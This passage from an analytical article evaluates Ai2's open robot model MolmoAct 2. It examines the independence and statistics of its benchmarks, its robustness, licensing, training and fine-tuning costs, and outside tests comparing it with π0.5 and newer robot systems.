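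The average lead on these eight tasks is also solid. Partial credit can only reduce the variation between trials compared with pass/fail scoring, so the standard error of the 15-point lead over OpenVLA-OFT is at most 2.9 points. The lead on other tasks is less certain. If the eight tasks were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% interval would be about 2 to 28 points for the average lead over OpenVLA-OFT, and from just above zero to about 36 points for the 18-point lead over π0.5.

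### How independent were the trials?

Ai2 calls the trials a "third-party benchmark". In its June newsletter, Ai2 (2026) says it hired Cortex AI to "independently validate" the model's two-armed performance.

Cortex AI, rather than Ai2's own staff, ran the trials, but it had a stake in a good result for the model. Ai2 paid it for the evaluation, and it had helped collect the recordings used to train MolmoAct 2. Two people from Cortex AI, Suveen Ellawela and its founder, Lucas Ngoo, are co-authors of the technical report, which credits both with work on real-world data collection, curation and evaluation.

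Testers make many small decisions during a real-robot test, such as where to place the objects, whether a tool is hanging properly, and how much partial credit to award. A tester who hopes for a particular result can influence it without meaning to. The report doesn't say whether the testers knew which model was controlling the arms.

Several facts also support the result. Fang and colleagues say that all five models were trained under the same protocol until they stopped improving. Each model had 50 trials per task, more than three times as many as in Ai2's zero-shot tests. The published table includes a task on which three rivals outscored MolmoAct 2 and another on which it scored only 14%.

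Ai2 also announced on 28 May that it had released all its evaluation rollouts, the recordings of the robots' attempts. In December, it still listed a public collection of rollouts on Hugging Face. If the recordings cover these trials, outsiders can rescore the attempts and check whether the testers treated the models equally, though they can't tell from recordings alone whether a different choice of tasks would have changed the ranking.

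The comparison may be unfair even though every model had the same training protocol, because settings that suit one model may suit another badly. Cosmos Policy had the best score at stacking cups but scored zero in 50 attempts at putting cups on a shelf. A fault in its training or setup for that task seems at least as likely as the model being completely unable to do it. If there was a fault, its average score is a poor measure of how good it could be. Ai2 also says it chose the best-performing checkpoint for its real-world tests, but doesn't explain how it chose or whether it did the same for the rival models.

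MolmoAct 2 also had the advantage of training on more than 720 hours of recordings from the same kind of arms before it was trained on any of the eight tasks. According to the report, the version of π0.5 it tested had been fine-tuned on DROID's single-arm recordings. This advantage is a good reason to choose MolmoAct 2 for a pair of YAM arms, but its lead could be much smaller on another two-armed robot. The two models were only three points apart on RoboEval, where neither had this advantage.

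### What happens when the scene changes?

Cortex AI recorded the demonstrations for each task with the objects in three layouts, then tested the models in the same three layouts. The 50.6% therefore measures performance in layouts that were included in the demonstrations.

In a smaller test, the models attempted altered versions of four of the tasks: stacking cups, returning test tubes, storing candy and preparing a pipette. The testers moved the objects outside the area covered in training, changed the lighting, rephrased the instruction or added unfamiliar objects to the scene. Each model had five trials per task for each kind of change.

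The next table adds each model's average on the same four tasks in the main trials. Fang and colleagues list MolmoAct 2-Think in their table for the changed scenes but call it just MolmoAct 2 in the text. The main trials used the base model.

| Model | Main trials | New positions | Lighting | Wording | Clutter | Average with changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct 2 | 48.6 | 26.3 | 62.1 | 60.4 | 54.1 | 50.7 |
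| OpenVLA-OFT | 39.4 | 13.8 | 46.3 | 51.3 | 48.3 | 39.9 |
| π0.5 | 33.1 | 15.0 | 33.7 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 27.0 |
| Cosmos Policy | 26.9 | 8.8 | 17.5 | 5.0 | 13.8 | 11.3 |
| X-VLA | 5.2 | 3.8 | 8.3 | 10.0 | 3.8 | 6.4 |

MolmoAct 2 scored highest for every kind of change, but each score comes from only 20 trials and has a standard error of up to about 11 points. Averaged over all 80 trials per model, its lead over OpenVLA-OFT is 10.8 points. This is at least 1.4 standard errors, so the lead may be real or due to chance.

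MolmoAct 2 scored higher with different lighting, wording or clutter than it had in the main trials. Such changes are unlikely to make a task easier, so the difference may come from depth prediction, scoring or chance. The test shows no sign that these changes hurt performance much, but measuring robustness properly would require testing the same model on the tasks with and without each change.

With objects in new positions, MolmoAct 2 scored little more than half of what it had in the main trials, and OpenVLA-OFT's score fell by almost two thirds. When demonstrations cover only three layouts, a network can do well by learning three sets of movements and choosing between them, without learning how the movement should change as the tray moves a few centimetres. Demonstrations from more layouts would probably help, but they would take more of an operator's time.

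Of the weaknesses the tests revealed, this one matters most in practice. Anyone who fine-tunes MolmoAct 2 for a real workplace has to keep the objects in fixed positions, as on a production line, or record enough demonstrations to cover the places where people will leave the objects.

### Could it work unattended?

Fang and colleagues criticise existing robot models for success rates that are too low for dependable use, even after fine-tuning. MolmoAct 2 did better than its rivals in the Cortex AI trials, but the same criticism applies to most of its scores.

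Small failure rates add up over a long job. If a robot completes each step with probability p, it completes n steps in a row with probability pⁿ. At 50% per step, a ten-step job succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. At 97%, MolmoAct 2's success rate on LIBERO, it succeeds about 74% of the time.

A second attempt at each failed step helps a lot. The probability of completing a step in at most two attempts is 1 − (1 − p)², which gives the last column:

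| Success rate per attempt | Ten steps, one attempt each | Ten steps, one retry allowed per step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| 67% | 1.8% | 32% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% |
| 97% | 74% | 99% |
| 99.5% | 95% | over 99.9% |

The figures in the retry column are optimistic because they hold only if the robot notices that it failed, the failure doesn't break or spill anything, and the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. A model that fails because an object is in an unfamiliar place will probably fail there again. MolmoAct 2 also has no separate output for reporting a failed step, so a person or another program would have to check.

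A success rate of two thirds might be useful for jobs whose steps don't depend on each other. A robot putting away toys can drop one and still put away the next, and someone can pick up any it dropped later. The same rate would not be acceptable for a series of laboratory steps in which one dropped tube ruins the experiment.

MolmoAct 2 had a perfect score on only one task in the Cortex AI trials, storing cups. Even 50 successes in 50 trials leave a 95% confidence interval for the success rate that extends down to about 93%. At that rate, the robot would put away ten cups without a mistake only about half the time. To put away ten cups without a mistake 95% of the time, it would need a success rate of at least 99.5% per cup, and testers would need roughly 600 consecutive successes to establish that rate with 95% confidence.

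## How open is it, and what does it take to adapt it?

A robot model can be open in its weights, training data, training code, or some combination. The weights let people run the model and train it further. The data lets them check what the model learned from and train other models on the same recordings. They also need the code to repeat the original training.

Ai2 released the weights, data and training code for MolmoAct 2 in two stages. On 5 May 2026 it published the weights, the new datasets and the action tokenizer, and said the training code was "coming soon". On 28 May it released the code, every dataset used in training, recordings of its test runs and the recipe for training the tokenizer. Hugging Face's LeRobot software added support for the model the same day. The technical report lists the training code as released, although the report came out about three weeks before the code.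 For the first MolmoAct, Lee and colleagues published the main training code 18 days after the launch and the fine-tuning code after ten weeks.

The SO-100/101 dataset is less self-contained than the others. According to *MolmoAct2, in depth*, Ai2's 3.46 MB download lists hobbyists' datasets and provides new instructions for them, while the recordings stay in the hobbyists' accounts. The row counts in Ai2's list of datasets fit this description. DROID has 17.8 million rows, about one per frame, but the SO-100/101 dataset has only 8,420 rows for 19.8 million frames.

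Anyone who wants to repeat the training therefore has to collect more than a thousand datasets from hundreds of people, any of whom can delete or replace theirs. These recordings supplied 27% of the examples in the first stage of robot training, so losing many of them would matter. If someone re-uploads their recordings in a different order, Ai2's instructions could be attached to the wrong videos.

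### Licences

The weights and code are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them if they keep the copyright and licence notices. One of the LIBERO models lacked a licence label on its download page, so hqfang proposed adding one in *Declare Apache-2.0 license*.

Ai2 also describes the model on Hugging Face as "intended for research and educational use" under its Responsible Use Guidelines. This seems at odds with the Apache 2.0 license, which allows commercial use. A company planning a product would do well to ask Ai2 what the statement means for commercial use.

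The licence for the weights doesn't cover the data. Ai2's *MolmoAct-Dataset*, the 2025 recordings also used to train the new model, has a Creative Commons licence (CC BY 4.0) that allows commercial use with credit. Each contributor chose the terms for their SO-100/101 recordings, and Ai2 dropped datasets with unsuitable licences. Anyone training a commercial model on the YAM or DROID recordings would need to check the terms of each.

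### Which "proprietary" models did it beat?

Ai2's announcement says that MolmoAct 2 outperforms "capable proprietary robotics models". In its June newsletter, Ai2 changed "capable" to "leading".

The main rival, π0.5, is "proprietary" only in that Physical Intelligence keeps its training data private. Outsiders can still train the model further. *π0.5* describes further training of all the model's parameters on Ai2's own YAM recordings. It also notes that the licence terms of Google's Gemma models apply, because π0.5 builds on one of them. Unlike Apache 2.0, those terms prohibit certain uses.

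The robot tests behind Ai2's claim didn't include the best closed robot models, so they don't show how MolmoAct 2 compares with those systems. Fang and colleagues describe frontier robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics as effectively closed, and a laboratory can't fine-tune a model on its own robot if the owner won't give it access. The report does include closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but it tested them only on questions about images and video.

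Other robot models also have public training data. Nvidia has released weights and fine-tuning code for its GR00T models, but only part of the data. Hugging Face released the weights and code of SmolVLA and trained it on hobbyists' public recordings, but SmolVLA did far worse than MolmoAct 2 on the SO-100. MolmoAct 2 stands out because it is this open and also competes with π0.5.

### The cost of training

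Fang and colleagues report the computing time for each stage in H100-hours, where one H100-hour is one H100 processor running for an hour.

| Stage | H100s | Hours | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one: motion as tokens | 64 | 90 | 5,760 |
| Stage two: action expert | 64 | 36 | 2,304 |
| YAM version | 64 | 36 | 2,304 |
| DROID version | 32 | 36 | 1,152 |
| SO-100/101 version | 32 | 36 | 1,152 |
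| Total | | | 12,672 |

The work in the table takes 12,672 H100-hours in total, which would cost about $38,000 at an illustrative price of $3 an hour. A group with 64 H100s could complete the two main stages and one robot version in under a week.

That is the cost of repeating a recipe that already works. Developing it cost more, because Ai2 also had to train the versions that it compared and rejected. The total also leaves out several other items:

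- **The vision model.** Ai2 doesn't give the hours for Molmo 2-ER, and Molmo 2 itself had to exist first.
- **MolmoAct 2-Think.** This variant needed its own stage two, with the same number of steps on 64 H100s.
- **The LIBERO version.** Fang and colleagues give 1,152 H100-hours for 50,000 steps. They give the same figure for 100,000 steps of the DROID version, with the same number of processors and batch size, so the LIBERO figure may be about twice too high.
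- **Labels.** Ai2 also ran other networks to write the new instructions and estimate the depth maps.
- **The YAM recordings.** One pair of arms recording without a break for eight hours every weekday would produce about 350 hours in two months. Collecting 720 hours took several setups or longer shifts, with people operating the arms throughout.

A group with no data could easily spend more on recordings than on computing, so releasing the YAM data may help other laboratories more than releasing the training code.

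### The reference robot

Ai2's reference setup costs under $6,000 and includes the two YAM arms, an Intel RealSense D435 camera, two D405 cameras, a desk mount from Amazon and an IKEA table. According to the technical report, every part is readily available.

The robot's $6,000 price, as of May 2026, covers the arms, cameras, mount and table, so each arm would have to cost less than $3,000. It doesn't include a computer with a graphics card or a device for steering the arms while recording demonstrations, so a working laboratory would cost more. I2RT Robotics donated some of the arms that Ai2 used in its own tests. According to Ai2, the company had no role in designing the tests or reporting the results.

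The model should run on a fairly modest graphics card with 16 GB of memory. Hugging Face measured a peak of 12.1 GiB with two cameras. It ran that test on an H100, and a cheaper card will be slower.

### Fine-tuning it for a new task

To teach MolmoAct 2 a new task, a user records demonstrations with the cameras and control scheme that the robot will use later. The software then needs the statistics for rescaling the new data, the setup and control mode to include in the prompt, the order of the cameras, and the number of commands per chunk. The user can start from Ai2's robot-specific version if the robot is one of the three that have one; otherwise, the general version is the natural starting point.

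The main choice left is how much of the network to train. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the parameters. Training only the action expert, about 12% of the model, takes less compute and leaves the vision-language model unchanged.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is in between. It freezes a large table of weights W and adds a small trainable correction:

W(new) = W + BA.

If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The rank, r, is small. For example, MolmoAct 2's language model has a width of 2,560, and a 2,560 × 2,560 table of weights has 6.55 million numbers. With r = 16, B and A together have 81,920, or 1.25% as many. Training needs much less memory because it tracks changes to only these two small tables.

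The next table combines Ai2's success rates on LIBERO with Hugging Face's memory measurements. Batch size is the number of examples the processor handles at once.

| What is trained | LIBERO average | LIBERO Long | Memory, batch of 8 | Memory, batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 97.20% | 93.2% | 48.3 GiB | 60.1 GiB |
| LoRA | 96.25% | 90.4% | 20.2 GiB | 41.3 GiB |
| Action expert only | 93.05% | 89.2% | 16.5 GiB | 21.4 GiB |

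Over 2,000 trials, LoRA failed 19 more times than full fine-tuning, a difference of about 1.7 standard errors that could be due to chance. Training only the action expert was clearly worse. The fairest comparison is with full fine-tuning that also left out training on action tokens. That scored 96.95%, which is 3.9 points higher, a gap of almost six standard errors. A likely reason is that the frozen vision-language model can't adapt to the new camera views and tasks.

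LIBERO has 2,000 demonstrations, far more than most users will record. For datasets of fewer than 200 demonstrations, Hugging Face now recommends LoRA for the vision-language model and full training for the action expert, and says this usually works at least as well as full fine-tuning. It gives no figures to support this, but the advice is plausible because training fewer parameters makes the model less able to memorise a small set of recordings.

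The same guide says official fine-tuning uses only continuous motion, but the technical report says Ai2 kept training on action tokens too. On LIBERO, the two approaches differed by only five trials in 2,000, so users can probably ignore the difference.

By these measurements, LoRA with small batches barely fits on a 24 GB card, but they come from an earlier version of LeRobot. The current version stores the action expert's numbers at higher precision, which probably adds a few gigabytes and could make LoRA too big for the card. Full fine-tuning needs a data-centre processor with either version.

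For each real-world test, Ai2 trained the model for 50,000 steps on eight H100 GPUs. If each training example took as long to process as it did for the DROID version, one task needed about 144 H100-hours, or 18 hours on the eight GPUs. That would cost roughly $430 at $3 per H100-hour, so for many users the operator's time will be the larger expense.

Users have fine-tuned the model on much smaller datasets than Ai2's. One user, atharva-pantheon, trained only the action expert on 44 demonstrations of stacking cubes. In *MolmoAct2 BimanualYAM oranges*, ASethi04 warns that the instruction for putting oranges in a bowl must match the training sentence exactly. Fine-tuning on a single sentence may therefore weaken the model's ability to follow other wording, which was one reason to use a language model.

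### Which robots need new demonstrations?

Any robot other than the three familiar types needs new demonstrations. Ai2 names humanoids and robots with hands as examples. The robot recordings used in training show arms with grippers, so the model has not been trained to balance on legs or move separate fingers.

Adapting the model to another two-armed robot with grippers is a much smaller change. *MolmoAct2 RoboDojo* describes a version for a pair of ARX X5 arms. Like the YAM version, this one outputs 14 joint and gripper positions per command, but its chunks contain 25 commands instead of 30. The new arms still need their own demonstrations, because the same numbers can put different arms in different positions.

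The format also limits each command to 32 numbers. A robot with two seven-joint arms and two ten-joint hands would need 34, before counting legs or a neck. Demonstrations alone wouldn't solve this problem, but a developer could control some joints with separate software or enlarge the model's input and output layers.

Even a supported robot may move the wrong way because of a software update. Hugging Face changed how LeRobot measures the joints of the SO-100/101 after people had recorded the training data. The update reversed the measured direction of one joint and shifted the zero points of two joints by 90°. The converted version of the model on Hugging Face corrects for this, but anyone who starts from Ai2's original files has to add the correction, both to run the model and to fine-tune it.

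### Why release it, and why hold back?

Fang and colleagues argue that secrecy slows science and prevents people from adapting models to their own robots. Ai2 also hopes that others will fix the model's weaknesses, such as that it can't react in the middle of a chunk of actions.

Different users need different parts of the release. Ai2's *MolmoAct 2 shows what open models can unlock for robotics* (2026) presents the winning entry at a hackathon as an example of what openness makes possible. The hackathon began on 15 May, almost two weeks before Ai2 released the training code, so the weights were enough for that project. The code and data matter more to researchers who want to know why the model works or fails.

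Companies have a commercial reason to withhold their data, because recordings are expensive and competitors can use them. The outside group that trained π0.5 on Ai2's YAM recordings was improving a rival to Ai2's own model. Ai2, as a non-profit, can count that as a success, but a company might not. Recordings from homes and workplaces can also show people who never agreed to have them published.

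Withholding the weights gives a developer more control over safety, because a developer that runs a model only on its own servers can correct a dangerous fault for every user or switch the model off. Ai2 can't do this with copies of MolmoAct 2 that people have already downloaded. Whoever runs the robot decides whether to follow the precautions in Fang and colleagues' description of the general version, which are to limit the robot's speed, workspace, torque and contact force, keep an emergency stop within reach and have a person supervise.

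## What have other groups found, and how does it compare with newer systems?

Outside groups have found that MolmoAct 2 is very reliable on simulated tasks it was trained on, but often fails when objects are in different places or the instruction calls for something new. π0.5 has the same weakness, and the gap between the two models is usually much smaller in these outside tests than in Ai2's own kitchen test.

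### What happens when LIBERO changes?

Because models have already practised the LIBERO tasks, a network could score well by repeating one movement per scene and hardly using the instruction. Zhou and colleagues introduced LIBERO-Pro in 2025 to expose this. It changes one part of the original tasks at a time:

- **Wording:** the instruction means the same but uses different words.
- **Objects:** some objects in the scene are different.
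- **Positions:** objects swap places.
- **Task:** the instruction names a different target or goal.

In *MotorMind*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) ran two of Ai2's released models on LIBERO-Pro as comparisons for their own system, also called MotorMind. In that system, a general-purpose VLM controls the arm through short commands, such as a direction and a distance in millimetres, then uses new images to revise its plan. The team had a stake in MotorMind's score, but no obvious reason to favour either MolmoAct 2 or π0.5.

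The table shows success rates in percent on three of the four LIBERO suites, excluding Long. The times are averages for the changed tasks. In Harness VLA, a general VLM plans and uses π0.5 for some of the movements. Its results here are from after ten practice rounds per task. In CaP-X, language models write programs that control the robot.

| System | Unchanged | Wording | Objects | Positions | Task | Average with changes | Time |
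|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct 2, LIBERO version | 100.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 62.9 | 8 s |
| π0.5, LIBERO version | 98.3 | 98.3 | 95.0 | 36.7 | 23.3 | 63.3 | 7 s |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3 | 96.7 | 86.7 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 51.2 | 7 s |
| Harness VLA | 80.0 | 75.0 | 66.7 | 53.3 | 66.7 | 65.4 | 2,184 s |
| MotorMind | 66.7 | 58.3 | 46.7 | 51.7 | 58.3 | 53.8 | 249 s |
| CaP-X | 13.3 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 19.2 | 320 s |
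| MolmoAct 2, general version | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9 s |

Each system made 240 attempts at the changed tasks, and MolmoAct 2 had only one fewer success than π0.5. On the unchanged tasks, it succeeded in all 60 attempts, which agrees with Ai2's near-perfect scores on these suites.

The pattern of failures suggests that MolmoAct 2 relies heavily on practised movements. These still work when the instruction is reworded or a bowl looks different, but not when the bowl has moved or the instruction names another object. The 95% score with new wording is weak evidence that the model understands language, because a model that ignored the instruction would also do well on that test.

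MotorMind works out each movement from the current pictures, so its score depends much less on what changes. With new positions and tasks, it succeeded in 66 of 120 attempts, compared with 40 for MolmoAct 2. But it did much worse than MolmoAct 2 on familiar tasks, and each attempt took about 30 times as long.

The general version of MolmoAct 2 failed all 300 attempts, even though Li and colleagues gave it the correct statistics for LIBERO's robot. The general versions of the other VLAs also scored at or near zero. This was expected because the general version needs further training before use.

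The same team also tested the models on 30 tasks in which something changes during the attempt. The counts here assume one attempt per task, which is consistent with the reported percentages. MolmoAct 2 succeeded in five of the ten tasks in which an object or container moved, compared with seven for π0.5 and nine for MotorMind. It succeeded in two of the five tasks that involved picking named objects off a conveyor belt, while π0.5 succeeded in none. MolmoAct 2 failed all five tasks in which the instruction changed partway through.

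Li and colleagues call these stress tests rather than precise measurements. The conveyor results are also weak evidence about fast reactions, because at the speed Li and colleagues list, 1.5 millimetres a second, an object barely moves while the robot carries out a chunk of actions.

### Can it follow instructions about space?

*Spa-Bench* (Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias, 2026) tested this on a real SO-101 arm at Imperial College London. The team recorded 1,200 demonstrations of six kinds of task, such as picking the smallest object, the third from the left or the one furthest from a pen. They trained every model on the same demonstrations and counted only complete successes.

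Their main test combines familiar parts in new ways. For example, the models practised picking up an upside-down striped cup and moving a white cup that happened to be upside down, though the instruction for the second task mentioned only "a white cup". In the test, a model sees two white cups, one upright and one upside down, and has to pick the upside-down one. The object, the idea and the movement are all familiar, so a failure is unlikely to come from difficulty handling a new object.

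The team then repeated 120 of these scenes with an instruction that named the object directly.

| Model | Practised combinations | New combinations | New combinations, 120 matched scenes | Direct instructions, same scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct 2 | 88 of 120 | 156 of 300 | 73 of 120 | 107 of 120 |
| π0.5 | 82 of 120 | 122 of 300 | 54 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 81 of 120 | 133 of 300 | 50 of 120 | 98 of 120 |

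(For GR00T N1.7, the table shows the better of two training methods. Another model, VLA-0, failed all 72 of its attempts.)

MolmoAct 2 leads π0.5 by 11 points on new combinations, or about 2.8 standard errors, so the difference is probably not due to chance. This is the best outside evidence that MolmoAct 2 can beat π0.5 on a real robot. Some of the lead may come from its spatial training or from the SO-100/101 recordings in its main training, but the experiment can't separate the two.

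It still failed almost half of the new combinations. With direct instructions it succeeded in 89% of the matched scenes, so clumsy movement doesn't explain most of these failures. Results were worst for instructions that required counting, such as "leave exactly two objects in the bowl". All three models in the table failed all 50 attempts at new combinations of this kind, nearly always by not moving.

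The models were also poor at recognising impossible requests. When no object had the requested state, or the requested position in a row didn't exist, all three models, including MolmoAct 2, still acted in every attempt.

Rewording the spatial instructions reduced MolmoAct 2's successes from 39 to 30 of 60, but rewording the direct instructions had no effect. This supports the suspicion about LIBERO-Pro that wording matters more when the instruction contains information the model needs.

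### Can better wording help?

Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, treated wording as something to optimise. Their method leaves the robot model unchanged and trains a separate VLM to give it instructions:

1. **Describe.** A VLM watches videos of the robot and writes down what it is doing at each moment.
2. **Search.** Another model rewrites the whole series of instructions in 16 ways. The robot model tries them, and the one that raises the success rate most is kept.
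3. **Train.** The separate VLM learns to produce such instructions from the current camera picture, so they can change as the task progresses.

The Carnegie Mellon team developed the method on π0.5, then applied it to MolmoAct 2. On a real Franka arm, MolmoAct 2 had to put a green cube in a blue basket and a red cube in an orange one. It succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts with the original instruction and 23 of 30 with learned instructions, a gain of about three standard errors. The model was evidently able to make the necessary movements more often than it did with the original instruction.

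The gain in simulation was smaller, from 32.5% to 40.6% over 500 attempts at LIBERO Long tasks with a different background and camera view. Ai2's LIBERO version scores 93.2% on the same suite in its usual form. If Jeong and colleagues used that version, the new background and camera view caused most of the failures, and better instructions prevented only a small share of them. In both tests, the method had already searched for good instructions under the same conditions, so its results with MolmoAct 2 don't show whether the learned instructions would help on a new task.

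### Does it break what it picks up?

LIBERO treats every object as unbreakable, so a robot can crush an egg on the way to the bowl and still be scored as successful. *ManiPhysicsBench* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) added fragile objects to LIBERO and used published material properties to calculate how much force each could withstand where the gripper held it.

They tested 12 models. MolmoAct 2 had the highest average success rate on the six more fragile objects, at 37.5%, ahead of π0 at 34.7% and π0.5 at 30.6%. Five of the other models never succeeded. But only 6.9% of MolmoAct 2's attempts succeeded without damaging the object, while π0 had the highest rate of damage-free success, at 11.1%. MolmoAct 2 moved the egg in half of its attempts and broke it every time. It moved the cherry tomato in every attempt and damaged it in two thirds of them.

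The rates are consistent with 12 attempts per object, in which case 6.9% and 11.1% would differ by only three attempts. The ranking is therefore uncertain, but all the models tended to grip too hard. Park and colleagues found that the gripper commands were mostly close to fully open or fully closed, whatever the object. Developers often reduce the gripper's position in training data to "open" or "closed", and a network can't learn a gentle grip from such labels.

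The team calculated the damage for only one gripper setting and one type of silicone pad. Its eggshell model predicted the measured breaking loads of half-eggshells to within 8–21%, but the team hasn't yet confirmed the damage predictions with a real robot. Anyone using MolmoAct 2 with fragile objects should still limit the gripper's force separately.

### Further tests by a team close to Ai2

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report more results on real robots in *OmniAct*. Five of them also worked on MolmoAct 2, so the results aren't independent, but the team's aim was to promote a different model. OmniAct has 400 million parameters and was trained entirely in simulation, on about 800,000 computer-generated robot arms. It receives a description of the arm's joints along with the pictures, so that it can control arms it wasn't trained on.

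On a real Franka arm, with objects placed up to the edge of its reach, MolmoAct 2 succeeded in 14 of 20 pick-and-place attempts. π0.5 succeeded in 13, OmniAct in 14 and DreamZero, a much larger model, in 15. MolmoAct 2's lead over π0.5 was therefore five points, with a 95% interval of about −24 to 34. In the kitchen test by Fang and colleagues, it led π0.5 by 48 points on the pass-or-fail tasks. Its larger lead in the kitchen test probably depended partly on the tasks and object positions that Ai2 chose.

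Fan's team also tested the YAM version without training it on the task, which Ai2 had not done in its own results. It succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts, compared with 13 for OmniAct, which had not been trained on a YAM arm. MolmoAct 2 often failed when the object was behind the container or farther away than the container. The arm had a fine-tipped gripper that neither model had trained with, so the result may be worse than with the standard gripper. Even so, a 35% success rate on simple picking and placing gives little support to Ai2's promise of two-armed skills without further training.

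In simulation, Fan and colleagues compared the older, simpler MolmoSpaces tasks with a newer set that has harder objects and more varied lighting, camera positions and instructions. MolmoAct 2 scored higher than π0.5 on the simpler set (37.9% vs. 33.8%) but lower on the newer one (22.5% vs. 28.2%). Most of the gap on the newer set came from opening drawers and doors, where π0.5 succeeded more than twice as often.

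Their table also helps explain the error margins in Ai2's original MolmoSpaces results. It lists the same four π0.5 scores with margins half as large, which match one standard error for 1,000 trials. Ai2's were therefore almost certainly 95% confidence margins, and its claim of a statistically significant lead holds up.

### Who uses it?

Ai2 counted more than 400,000 downloads of MolmoAct 2 models and datasets combined in the first weeks. That total doesn't show how many people or robots used them, or whether anyone got a robot to work. A laboratory that sets up several computers adds several downloads, and an automatic test that fetches the model every night can add hundreds.

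The Cong Lab at Stanford piloted the model on gene-editing experiments, but Ai2 gave no success figures, so outsiders can't tell how much work it saved. Laboratory work is hard for this model, which averaged 33% at preparing a pipette in the Cortex AI trials, even after training on that task. A pilot could still be useful if a person supervises the robot and repeats the failed steps.

Ai2 has also published an interview with a user. It gives an example of how the model is used, but Ai2 chose the user, so the example may not be typical. The research described above is stronger evidence of adoption because several groups with no ties to Ai2 ran the model and reported its failures.

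### How does it compare with systems from late 2026?

Several newer systems have strong results, but most of their developers haven't tested them against MolmoAct 2. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that a humanoid robot packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success in a proof of concept. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested general-purpose models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts.

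GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, can also control robot arms. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) tested it on ten simulated tasks from the RoboLab benchmark, mostly picking and placing with a single Franka arm. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts, compared with 18 for π0.5. On RoboDojo, a two-arm benchmark that includes folding clothes and building towers, it succeeded in only 13 of 50. That rose to 24 when it could accept or correct movements proposed by π0.5.

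The main obstacle is how long GPT-6 Astra takes to respond. In a simulated walking test, 30 seconds of movement required 250 calls averaging almost 40 seconds each, so the simulation had to pause for more than two and a half hours in total. A call to MolmoAct 2 takes 0.18 seconds. A slow general model that plans and a fast VLA that moves the arm could complement each other, as GPT-6 Astra and π0.5 did on RoboDojo, but the Galbot Team didn't try MolmoAct 2 as the fast VLA.

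Fan and colleagues made the only direct comparison of MolmoAct 2 and GPT-6 Astra, using simulated arms that neither model had seen. Across three kinds of task, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 41.1% of attempts, the Franka version of MolmoAct 2 in 8.0% and π0.5 in 10.1%. GPT-6 Astra made only about 73 attempts, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The test suits a general model like GPT-6 Astra, because VLAs normally need demonstrations from a new arm before they can control it.

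Specialised robot models have also advanced. *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (2026) presents NAVA-WAM, a world-action model, which learns to predict both how the scene will change and what the robot should do. *FoveaVLA* (2026) replaces the wrist camera with a model that chooses which part of the picture to examine closely. The Galbot Team lists published scores on the ten RoboDojo tasks of 32 to 38 out of 100 for DM0.5, Galaxea, Xiaomi R1 and OpenWAM, compared with 24 for π0.5. The list doesn't include MolmoAct 2, although a RoboDojo version of that model exists.

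| System | Test | Result | π0.5 in the same comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct 2 | Real Franka, four tasks in Ai2's kitchen | 56 of 60 | 27 of 60 |
| MolmoAct 2 | Real Franka, Fan and colleagues' test | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| DreamZero | Real Franka, Fan and colleagues' test | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| NAVA-WAM | Real Franka, its developers' test | 14 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| FoveaVLA | MolmoSpaces, nine tasks | 22.4% | 17.8% |
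| GPT-6 Astra | RoboLab, ten simulated tasks | 49 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Simulated humanoid, ten tasks | 61 of 100 | – |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Humanoid packing car parts | 96% | – |

The third column is not a sound basis for ranking the systems. Packing car parts on a production line and putting a pipette in a tray require different robots and different movements, so scores of 96% on one and 93% on the other don't show which model is better. Time limits and scoring rules also differ, and a simulator that pauses for a slow model removes a handicap the model would have on a real robot.

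π0.5, in the last column, took part in most of the tests, but its results vary too much to make it a reliable baseline for comparing them. On real Franka arms, its success rate in the table ranges from 45% to 65%. Its average on MolmoSpaces is 34.5% in Ai2's report, 28.2% on the newer scenes and 17.8% in the published scores that the FoveaVLA team used. That team also gave its own model different camera views and exact depth from the simulator, so even its comparison with π0.5 isn't like for like.

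*RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion after assessing 12 versions of four other robot models, including OpenWAM. It scored each on success, cost and quality of evidence, but did not rank them overall because the test conditions differed and some measurements were missing. Ranking MolmoAct 2 against the newer systems would require running them all on the same robot, with the same objects, time limits and scoring.
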